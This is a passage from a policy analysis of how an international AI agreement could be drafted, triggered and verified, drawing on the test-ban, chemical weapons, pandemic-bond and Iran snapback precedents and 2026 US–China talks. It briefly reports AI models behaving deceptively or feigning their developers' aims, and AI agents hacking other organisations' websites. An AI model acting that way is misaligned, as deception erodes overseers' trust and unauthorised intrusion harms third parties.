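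Leaving a sensor's error margin blank in an AI agreement would do little harm, because tests will supply the figure. Drafters would run into the same trouble as the WHO if they left blank how many sites each country must open, who pays for the equipment, or whether military data centres count, because more research won't settle those questions. If the negotiators can't settle them either, it's better to know that before anyone relies on the text.

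### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the fullest draft AI agreement of this kind in November 2025. It would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it, and they suggest building up to it in stages. The draft can still serve as an example of how to divide an agreement into fixed and changeable parts.

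The draft fixes many details. The United States and China lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It separately caps further training of existing models at 10²³. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility within 120 days of entry into force.

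Scher and colleagues call many of these numbers guesses and think a real treaty might keep such figures out of its main text. They leave other matters to annexes that don't exist yet, including the exact definition of an AI chip, how to monitor chip factories and how to destroy old chips.

Under the draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body would choose the methods for checking how chips are used. The draft lists methods including human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and re-running declared work. The list is explicitly open-ended, so the body could add an AI verifier without an amendment.

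If the technical body finds that the available methods can't give "sufficient assurance", the chips must stay switched off while inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they are off. This gives owners a strong reason to help find a method that works. The pandemic annex has no comparable rule, so delay there does the negotiating governments little harm until the next outbreak. However, the draft never defines sufficient assurance, so the technical body would have to set a standard of proof case by case, when the main text ought to contain one.

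The technical body's director-general normally proposes changes to the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, but can make them at once if waiting would create a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any council member can veto it. If efficiency triples each year, a limit in effect loosens by only about 10 per cent in 30 days. In an emergency this is far better than anything in the Montreal Protocol. But a lasting change needs approval from both Washington and Beijing, so either could let a tighter limit expire.

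Countries outside the council would also have reason to complain, because they would have to follow rule changes they had no vote on. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because a rule is easier to update when fewer states must agree. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, developing countries can block an adjustment together. The draft leaves room for more council members, and the states with the most bargaining power would presumably demand seats before they signed.

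A smaller problem is that the clause letting the technical body propose changes lists the articles it covers but omits the one on restricted research, even though that article refers back to the same procedure. A government that opposed a new research restriction could use the omission to argue that the body had no power to propose it.

### A clause for an AI verifier

A clause that admitted an AI verifier into a two-party agreement might read as follows. The figures are only illustrations.

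1. Each party will let the other confirm that no data centre on its territory carries out a training run above the limit in Annex A.
2. Inspectors may use any method in Annex B. The technical body may add a method, including one that relies on AI, if it detects at least 95 per cent of staged violations and wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of permitted runs. Both parties will design the tests.
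3. An addition takes effect after 90 days unless a party objects and gives a technical reason. The parties will then repeat the disputed test once, and its result will be final.
4. A new method gives inspectors no access to places or data beyond those in Annex C.
5. Any change to an AI system's trained parameters, instructions or supporting software makes it a new method.
6. A finding by an AI system entitles a party to request an inspection. It does not prove a breach.
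7. Where no method in Annex B can check a group of chips, the host will keep them switched off.

A state might well reject paragraph 2 if its rival had built the AI system, because good test results wouldn't rule out a hidden flaw that made the system overlook one country's violations. Error rates would also cause arguments. If a country carries out 1,000 permitted runs a month, a system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them will produce about ten false alarms. If there were also one real violation that month, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Paragraph 6 therefore requires a human inspection before anyone alleges a breach, though a host with secrets to protect would dislike ten extra inspections a month.

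Paragraph 3 is a mild form of tacit acceptance, and security agencies would probably object to it most. Their real reason for refusing a device may be secret. For example, they may know how it could leak data from a particular building, and they couldn't say so without revealing the weakness. But if a host could refuse without giving a reason, it could keep every effective method out of the annex. The same conflict arises with approved-equipment lists, such as the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

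Paragraph 5 protects both sides against a system altered after the tests. It also means a security patch would put the verifier out of use for at least 90 days. An exception for urgent patches would avoid this delay, but a patch is also an obvious way to introduce an altered version. The agreement could require both sides to read the code of each patch and test it for a few days, if they were willing to share the code with each other.

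The United States would have the most to lose under paragraph 7, since it has more AI chips than any other country. It would probably ask for a grace period in which unchecked chips could keep running. China would then want to know how large a training run the United States could finish before the period ended.

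## Triggers and standby promises

A standby agreement with a clear text and a flexible annex can still fail when governments need it. The trigger (the event, measurement or vote that activates the agreement) may never fire, or it may fire and a party that promised money, troops or access may not deliver. A more sensitive trigger won't solve both problems, because parties that expect to be called on often will promise less or look for reasons to refuse.

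### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger can be a measured threshold, where a figure passes an agreed limit, such as a number of deaths or the amount of computing used to train a model. It can also be a finding by a named expert body that a danger is serious enough, or a vote, which leaves the decision to the governments.

| Trigger | Speed | False alarms | Missed alarms | Openness to manipulation |
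|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Fast if the figures arrive quickly | Few if the conditions are strict | Common when the danger takes a form the drafters didn't foresee | A party can stay just under the limit or report false figures |
| Expert finding | Days to months, depending on access | Depends on how cautious the experts are | Fewer for new dangers, more if the experts lack access | A party can withhold evidence or influence who the experts are |
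| Vote | A day if governments agree, never if they don't | Rare, unless one member can activate the agreement alone | Common if one member can block it | Governments can trade votes for unrelated favours |

Drafters often try to reduce false alarms by requiring several conditions at once. Suppose a trigger has six conditions, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being met in time in a real emergency. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six are met is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being met in a harmless event, the chance of a false alarm is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 per cent. Real conditions tend to be met together, so both results are probably too low, but every added condition makes the trigger more likely to fail in a real emergency. In extreme cases, an agreement stays dormant for decades, as the test-ban treaty has under its entry-into-force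 rule.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank used a trigger of this kind in its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which it set up after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa to get funds quickly to the poorest countries during large outbreaks. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the facility's insurance was worth up to $425 million, of which $320 million came from bonds and the rest from contracts with insurers. Donor governments paid the premiums. Investors earned interest and stood to lose some of their money if an outbreak met the conditions for a payout.

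An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people, but the insurance paid nothing. For Ebola, the bonds required at least 250 deaths and at least 20 in a second country, and Uganda recorded only a handful. These conditions suited an outbreak like the 2014 epidemic, which had spread across three countries, much better than a long, deadly outbreak inside one large country.

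The measured threshold had failed, but Congo still got money from the facility through cash grants, which a steering body could approve without any of these conditions. Australia, Germany and Japan held the votes on that body. The World Bank paid out $50 million this way for this outbreak in 2019. Such grants moved within days of approval.

For a coronavirus, the insurance paid only if all six of these conditions held:

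- The outbreak had caused at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that the World Bank lends to.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases.
- At least two countries had each recorded 20 or more deaths.
- Cases in the countries that the Bank lends to were growing exponentially, as judged by AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm.

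The World Health Organization learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019. The 12-week rule, counted from that date, barred any payment before 24 March 2020. The growth condition was first met on 31 March, but AIR needed figures from the following week to confirm it and did not report until mid-April. The steering body allocated the money on 27 April, nearly 17 weeks after the first reports. Recipients had all of it by the end of September.

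The payment came to $195.84 million. Coronaviruses had a claim on all of the insurance's $150 million second class but on only a sixth of its $275 million first class:

$$150 + 0.1667 \times 275 \approx 195.84$$

This averaged about $3 million for each of the 64 countries that shared it. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) calls the facility slow and late, because it released money only after an outbreak had caused a set number of cases and deaths. Strohecker's *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout* (2020) reports that even once the bond was set to pay, it was unclear when the funds would reach the countries in need.

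In its defence, the World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the bonds' trigger was met, so the money may have reached many of them early in their outbreaks. But reported cases depend on testing, and poor countries could do little of it in early 2020. The bonds did quite well as insurance. They never paid for a minor outbreak, and donors had spent $107.2 million on premiums. But they were a weak emergency response, and the World Bank didn't renew them when they matured in July 2020.

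The strict conditions presumably kept the premiums down, because investors would have demanded more interest for a trigger that fired more easily. Companies and governments that would have to stop training AI models have a similar reason to want strict conditions, and they would take part in negotiating them.

### Reversing the vote

In the UN Security Council, one permanent member's veto can normally block new sanctions. The Council reversed this for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Its Resolution 2231 lifted earlier sanctions but let any participant in the deal complain of significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

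France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" clause on 28 August 2025, when Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. A resolution to keep the sanctions off won only four of the Council's 15 votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the complaint.

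The clause was quick and hard to block, but it led to disputes about who could use it. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China called the European complaint invalid. The trigger worked, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, refused to treat the sanctions as binding.

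A snapback clause also needs suspended measures that it can restore. In an AI agreement, the United States could relax its export controls on advanced chips while China accepted inspections. Once the clause was triggered, the controls would return after 30 days unless both governments voted to keep them off. China could suspend its own controls on rare-earth exports on the same terms. With only two parties, though, either could trigger the clause at will, so it would amount to a right to leave on 30 days' notice, which may be the most that either would accept.

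### What AI triggers would measure

If-then commitments put the trigger inside a company's safety policy. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies along these lines.

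The main example is a model that can act as an expert adviser on weapons. It crosses the tripwire if it would give a malicious non-expert with a college education, about $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company couldn't meet those conditions, it shouldn't even keep the model. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other capabilities could serve as tripwires.

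No one can test this tripwire directly, because that would require volunteers to build and release real weapons. Researchers could instead give people laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen and compare those who had the model's help with those who didn't, but this takes time and money. In 2024 most tests just asked a model questions about chemistry or biology, which is easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well doesn't establish that it has reached it, so false alarms become more likely as models improve. A test can also miss a danger if the testers don't know how to bring out the model's full ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire.

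Under these policies the company ran the tests and decided whether the tripwire had been crossed. Karnofsky saw this as a way to experiment, and wanted outside auditors and then regulators to take over. He also thought early commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a company from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it safer to sign up. But companies are most likely to need the trigger in a close race, when several of them could use the escape clause at once.

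*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI has already crossed tripwires that people might have written in 2020. Models have behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. Tripwires are easy to choose in hindsight, and a real list from 2020 might have looked different. Still, people get used to alarming results that arrive one at a time, which is a good reason to write tripwires down early.

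*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes applying one company's trigger to its competitors as well. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after studying the capability and taking adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett consider ways to organise this, including an agreement among the companies, a shared auditor and a legal requirement.

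Pausing together removes much of the fear that a rival will pull ahead, but companies would still differ in whether they want a pause. The leading company has the most to lose and may prefer weak tests, while a company that has fallen behind might welcome an alarm. A shared auditor would be harder to manipulate than the companies' own testers. If the law required the joint pause, competition authorities would be less likely to treat it as a cartel.

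Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, crossing a computing threshold would trigger audits, and a finding by the safety institutes could halt development. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would also approve how often to test a model during development, with access to its inner workings.

Computing is easier to measure, but experts disagree widely about where to set the limit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The highest limit could miss dangerous models, but the lowest would flag far more harmless ones. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computing used after a model's initial training, since this later computing can make the model more capable.

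The finding would depend on tests that the UK's institute says can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues would require developers to convince the institutes that a model's risk is acceptable, so uncertainty would count against the developer. Luca Righetti, whom they cite, suggests working backwards from evidence that would clearly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build a biological weapon. Such a trial would cause few false alarms, but it might not produce a result before the danger arrived.

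It is also unclear whose finding would count. For security reasons, an institute may be able to test only models developed in its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let a body from the other country clear that country's models on its own word. The treaty also leaves each government to enforce a pause on its own companies. A joint panel could make the finding instead, if both governments let its members see the models. Each government would then worry about espionage, and a panel with an even number of members could deadlock.

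Chatham House wants governments to agree on "red lines" before a crisis. It also wants domestic emergency powers to take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Someone must still decide whether a state or company has crossed a red line. If the accused party makes that decision, the trigger will probably fail in the cases that matter most.

### Promises that parties kept

Central banks have the best record on standby promises. In October 2013 the US Federal Reserve and the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Canada made their currency swap lines permanent. The European Central Bank, for example, can swap euros for dollars with the Federal Reserve at the day's exchange rate. The two banks reverse the swap at the same rate on a fixed date, and the European Central Bank pays interest. It lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area and bears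 the loss if one of them doesn't repay.

When banks around the world ran short of dollars in March 2020, the six central banks lowered the price of these loans and offered them for longer periods. Within days the Fed opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, as it had for the same nine in 2008. Total borrowing peaked at about $450 billion in late May.

Keeping the promise cost the Fed little. It creates the dollars it lends, holds foreign currency until it is repaid, and earns interest. The lending also protected American markets, since foreign banks would otherwise have sold American assets to get dollars. The lines were ready to use because several of the central banks offered dollars every week, even in calm times.

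The swap lines show that a standby promise can work at enormous scale, but they are an imperfect model for an agreement between rivals. The six permanent members are close partners who already trusted one another, and the Fed has no such line with China's central bank. Central bankers can also act without a parliament's approval.

### Promises that failed

Article 43 of the 1945 UN Charter calls on members to sign agreements that would put forces at the Security Council's disposal. The five permanent members tried to draft a model agreement in the late 1940s but couldn't agree on its terms, and no state ever signed one. In the early 1990s the UN tried a weaker arrangement, a list of the troops and equipment that governments were willing to keep ready, though they could still refuse any request. The UN Security Council (1994) welcomed proposals for these arrangements on 3 May 1994, almost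 four weeks into the genocide in Rwanda.

Two weeks later the Council voted to expand its small mission there to 5,500 troops. Nineteen governments had pledged to keep troops on standby, but according to the United Nations' *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace* (1995), none agreed to take part. By late May the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had firm offers from Ghana, Ethiopia and Senegal. The Council had also only partly triggered the deployment. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that it was holding back all but a few hundred soldiers until Boutros-Ghali could show progress towards a ceasefire, consent from the warring parties, a timetable and commitments of troops.

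In a letter that June, the United Nations (1994) listed contributions that other countries were interested in making but hadn't committed to. Australia might send a medical company, Italy 20 trucks and Russia eight helicopters. By 25 July the mission had about 550 troops, a tenth of its authorised strength. A later United Nations inquiry blamed a lack of political will. Laegreid, in a study of peacekeeping in Rwanda, considers the standby list an improvement because it gave UN officials a clearer idea of what might be available. But the officials' main problem in 1994 was that governments didn't want to send troops. Ten Belgian peacekeepers had died on the first day of the genocide, and people still remembered the American deaths in Somalia the year before.

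Boutros-Ghali responded in January 1995 by proposing a reserve force for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* describes units that would have stayed in their home countries but trained to common standards, used the same equipment and held regular joint exercises. Training could have made the troops faster, but governments could still have refused to send them. A group of mostly European countries later created a similar standby brigade. It joined a UN mission to Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, after the two countries had stopped fighting, and disbanded in 2009.

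The European Union's Battlegroups had better training and a clearer timetable. From 2007 the EU aimed to keep two of them on duty at a time, each with about 1,500 soldiers who could deploy within ten days of a decision. That decision had to be unanimous, and the countries on duty paid most of the costs. In late 2008 the UN asked the EU for a temporary force in eastern Congo, but the EU did not send one. It had never used a Battlegroup by 2025, when it launched a force of up to 5,000 troops. A government with soldiers on duty could oppose a mission before the EU approved it, so it didn't have to break its promise openly.

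WHO's vaccine contracts ran into a different problem when COVID-19 came, because they covered only influenza. Under a framework that WHO's members adopted in 2011, vaccine makers agreed to donate part of their production in an influenza pandemic, or set it aside for WHO at affordable prices, in return for access to virus samples. WHO expected roughly 400 million doses. For COVID-19, the international vaccine-sharing programme COVAX had to negotiate new deals while rich countries bought up the early supply. Its first delivery reached Ghana in February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. No one knows whether the companies would have kept their promises in an influenza pandemic. The unfinished annex to the pandemic agreement is partly an attempt to extend this arrangement to other diseases.

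### Why some promises hold

| Promise | Cost when the call comes | Benefit to the party that delivers | Regular use | Scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank swap lines | Low | High, as it protects its own markets | Weekly | Any shortage of the currency | Kept in 2020 |
| UN standby troops | High, including deaths | Usually small | Separate decision each time | Any UN mission | None of 19 governments agreed in 1994 |
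| EU Battlegroups | High for the countries on duty | Small or uneven | Exercises only | Most kinds of crisis | Never deployed by 2025 |
| WHO vaccine contracts | Moderate, through lost sales | Access to virus samples | None | Influenza only | Did not apply to COVID-19 |

Cost and benefit matter most. If *b* is what a party gains by delivering, *r* is what it would lose by breaking its word and *c* is the cost of delivering, it will probably keep the promise when

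$$b + r \geq c$$

When a party signs a standby promise, it may consider the expected cost rather than the full cost. If the promise has a 5 per cent chance of being called and would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $50 million. Once the call comes, the cost is the full $1 billion, so a government can sign in good faith and still refuse later.

A promise to stop training AI models would be more like a promise of troops to the UN than the Fed's promise of dollars. The burden would fall mainly on whoever was ahead, and it would be greatest when a new model seemed most valuable. Letting inspectors check a data centre is less of a burden, particularly if the equipment is already in place. An agreement could therefore start with inspections and a short automatic pause, and require a further decision for a longer pause.

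Regular use would help too. For example, both sides could stop a declared training run for one day every few months so that inspectors could practise. With 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, each one-day drill would cost $4.8 million. A 30-day pause would cost $144 million, and the developer might also lose some of its lead. The drills would reveal faulty equipment and missing permits, and if a government refused one, its rival would have early warning that it might refuse the longer pause too. Taking part wouldn't prove that a government would accept the longer pause, just as the Battlegroups' exercises didn't prove that anyone would deploy them.

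A standby promise has to cover dangers its drafters didn't foresee. A promise limited to large training runs could leave out a model that becomes dangerous through later training, or through many copies working together. Covering any AI system with a listed dangerous capability would avoid this gap, but the parties would depend on tests and expert judgement instead of a computing limit, which is easier to check. They could keep the computing limit as an automatic trigger for inspections and let either side call for a joint expert finding on dangers that fall outside it.

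## Standing bodies that start work before the treaty

Experts can make a joint finding about a dangerous AI system only if they already share methods and data and someone has the right to examine the system. Governments have sometimes set up bodies to prepare for this kind of work before a treaty existed or took effect, most thoroughly for the ban on nuclear tests. Scientists from rival states began preparing 20 years before that treaty was ready to sign. A preparatory commission, which sets up the systems a treaty needs before it takes effect, has since built and run a worldwide monitoring network, but it still has no right to send inspectors anywhere.

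### Twenty years of practice

In the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, since a small explosion can look much like an earthquake. Sweden proposed that scientists study the technical problem while the political one was still unsolved. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. Its members, mostly seismologists, had to specify a global network of stations, a way to send the data quickly, and procedures for the centres that would receive it.

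They couldn't keep politics out of the work. The Soviet Union wanted the centres that handled data to be under the complete control of their host states. The United States didn't want the report to commit it to any option, so it asked the group to describe several, including one with no international centre. Sweden and Bulgaria wanted a firm recommendation.

The group spent most of the next two decades testing its design. In 1984 it ran a trial in which countries sent one another short summaries of the signals they had recorded. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts reported that this was the first test to regularly use the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system, which already carried weather data across Cold War borders. In a second trial, in 1991, countries also sent full recordings. The third began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996),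 while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty.

Under the mandate for those negotiations, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, diplomats were to take the group's work into account. They had a text in a little over two and a half years, but the evidence is mixed on whether the seismologists deserve credit for that speed. Ringdal considers seismic monitoring the best developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely thanks to the group. But the negotiators also included three technologies that had no comparable group behind them: the detection of sound waves in the oceans, of very low-frequency sound in the air, and of radioactive particles and gases. The end of the Cold War probably had more to do with the timing. The group did remove one excuse for delay, because by 1995 a government that doubted a global seismic network was feasible could look at one that was running.

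Governments could also join the group without accepting a test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons for more than a decade while their scientists designed a system to detect tests. A similar group on AI would suit governments that want to keep the option of an agreement without promising to sign one.

### A network without a treaty

The states that signed the test-ban treaty set up its preparatory commission (CTBTO) in November 1996. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the commission's task as making the verification system fully operational by the time the treaty enters into force.

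The complete network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of June 2025, the CTBTO had installed 301 of the stations and certified 292 of them as meeting its specifications (CTBTO, 2025). Including laboratories, 307 of the 337 facilities are certified, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The commission's budget of roughly $130 million a year comes to a little under $400,000 per planned facility, but it also pays for the data centre in Vienna, the headquarters and inspector training.

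The commission certified its first facilities in 2000 and its 300th in 2019, or about 15 a year. It has added only about seven since. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* explains that the few remaining sites pose the hardest logistical and political problems. The older stations also need maintenance and new equipment, and CTBTO (2026) describes the long-term upkeep of the network as a central focus of the commission's work in 2025.

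The network was useful well before it was this large. When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, roughly 60 per cent of the facilities were in place. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, although its yield was less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas. Calculations of how the wind had carried the gas were consistent with a release from North Korea.

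More than 100 stations recorded North Korea's sixth test, in September 2017. The growth of the network explains only part of the increase, because the explosion was also much bigger. The commission put it at magnitude 6.1, compared with 4.1 in 2006. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2017 signal was larger by a factor of

$$10^{6.1 - 4.1} = 100$$

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. NORSAR, the Norwegian research institute that runs some of the stations, says in *About the Treaty* that the commission was able to share its data with other countries after the explosions.

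### Thirty years without an inspection

Seismic data can show where and when an explosion happened and how large it was, but they can't prove that it was nuclear. Proof requires radioactive traces, which may stay underground. After North Korea's second test, in 2009, the network found none, even though it had more stations than in 2006.

The treaty's remedy is on-site inspection, which any member could request. The Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide. If at least 30 of its 51 members agreed, a team of up to 40 inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

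Until the treaty enters into force, there is no Executive Council to approve an inspection request and no state is obliged to admit an inspection team, so the commission can only practise. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014 and a preparatory one in Hungary in 2024, and it chose Namibia to host the next full exercise in 2026.

The gap matters most for very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Russia denied it. The monitoring network can't reliably detect explosions that small, and nobody had the right to send inspectors to check.

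The treaty is not in force because all 44 listed states must ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing. Each of the 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. China, Russia and Britain were among those that insisted on a rule of this kind, because they wanted India, Pakistan and Israel to be bound. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

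Even if each of the 44 independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 41 per cent. Governments can't amend the list because the treaty permits amendments only after it enters into force.

The test-ban treaty has 178 ratifications but is still not in force. If ratification by any 65 countries had been enough, as it was for the chemical weapons treaty, it would have taken effect in the early 2000s, but inspectors would still have had no right to enter North Korea, the United States or China. Counting any country's ratification brings inspections sooner to the countries that accept them, but these are often the countries that cause the least concern. There is little question that an AI agreement between the United States and China should require both to ratify, because it would achieve little without either. The drafters would still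 have to decide whether other countries must ratify before it takes effect. Requiring 20 other governments to do so would give each of them a veto over inspections in the two countries that matter most.

### What the chemical weapons inspectors had on the first day

The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention began work in The Hague in February 1993, a little over four years before the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The authority to inspect began that day, and the commission handed over a working secretariat, trained inspectors, draft manuals and the forms on which governments would declare their stocks and factories.

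The commission also passed several unsettled disputes on to the new organisation. Governments disagreed, for example, about how dilute a controlled chemical had to be in a mixture before companies could stop declaring it, and about how to decide whether weapons made between 1925 and 1946 were still usable. Some of these arguments lasted more than a decade. The outside laboratories that would analyse inspectors' samples were not designated until late 1998, and many governments sent in their first declarations late.

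The planners also underestimated the international inspectors' workload. They expected the United States and Russia to inspect each other's stockpiles under a separate agreement, but it never took effect. Late in the preparations, they still didn't know whether these two countries, the largest owners of chemical weapons, would be members. The United States ratified four days before the convention entered into force, and Russia six months after.

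The commission did well at tasks that needed time and money, such as hiring, training and writing manuals, but badly where governments disagreed about their obligations. The pandemic agreement's negotiators have also struggled with such disagreements. A preparatory commission for AI would probably have similar successes and failures.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee use either. Any member of the convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. By 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had asked for one.

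### The AI bodies that exist now

The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to the seismologists' group. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results, partly to learn how much the results depend on the test's method or language. This is useful preparation, because two governments that measure the same model differently are likely to disagree about whether it crosses a threshold.

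But China is not a member of the network, whereas the Soviet Union took part in the seismologists' trials. Institutes also generally see an unreleased model only when its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Office has more power, since EU law lets it demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe and evaluate those models itself. However, the network can't use that power in other countries.

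The UN General Assembly created two newer bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both include countries that the institutes' network leaves out. Their mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, and the panel's reports may not prescribe policy. The panel could help governments agree on what the evidence shows, but it has no data of its own and no right to collect any.

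### The US–China channel

Washington and Beijing had last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks. In Washington that September, the two presidents agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on the incident channel.

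War on the Rocks (2026) notes that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism, and judges them instead as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. It describes how the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, led to a 1987 agreement on special centres for reducing nuclear risk. The centres carried the notifications that arms control treaties required. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 President Obama used the link to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. A simple channel can therefore take on verification work later, although here the centres came 24 years after the hotline. Such measures are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

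The channel was still vague when the leaders prepared to meet again in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end. The answers would matter if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a test, much as OpenAI's agents had already hacked into other organisations' websites. An American official would need to know whether to report the intrusion, to whom, and how soon. Chinese officials would want evidence that it wasn't deliberate, and the two sides would need to have agreed beforehand on what sort of evidence to accept.

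In a speech on 10 November, before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A real exchange would begin to fill the gap left by China's absence from the institutes' network.

The first-hand accounts of the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November differ in emphasis. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries Xinhua's account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions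 autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that he had promised fellow leaders in Shenzhen the day before that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. That would favour a small bilateral commission over anything run by the United Nations.

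The summit produced a stronger political signal than September's, but few new mechanisms. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, or which operations count as major. The promise would be very hard to check in any case, because an inspector would have to know how an army makes its decisions.

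None of the AI bodies that existed in late November 2026 had the power to verify an agreement between states. The table compares them with the older bodies.

| Body | Shared methods | Data exchange | Trained staff | Authority to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic experts' group, 1976–96 | Yes, after three trials | During trials | National scientists | None |
| Test-ban preparatory commission | Yes | Continuous | Yes | None until entry into force |
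| Chemical weapons preparatory commission, 1993–97 | Mostly | None until entry into force | Yes | None until entry into force |
| Network of AI institutes | Partly, without China | Results of joint tests | Yes, in each institute | None as a network |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Reviews of research only | None | 40 experts, not inspectors | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Expected exchange on testing | Alerts about incidents, once it works | No joint staff | None |

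### Could AI researchers copy the seismologists?

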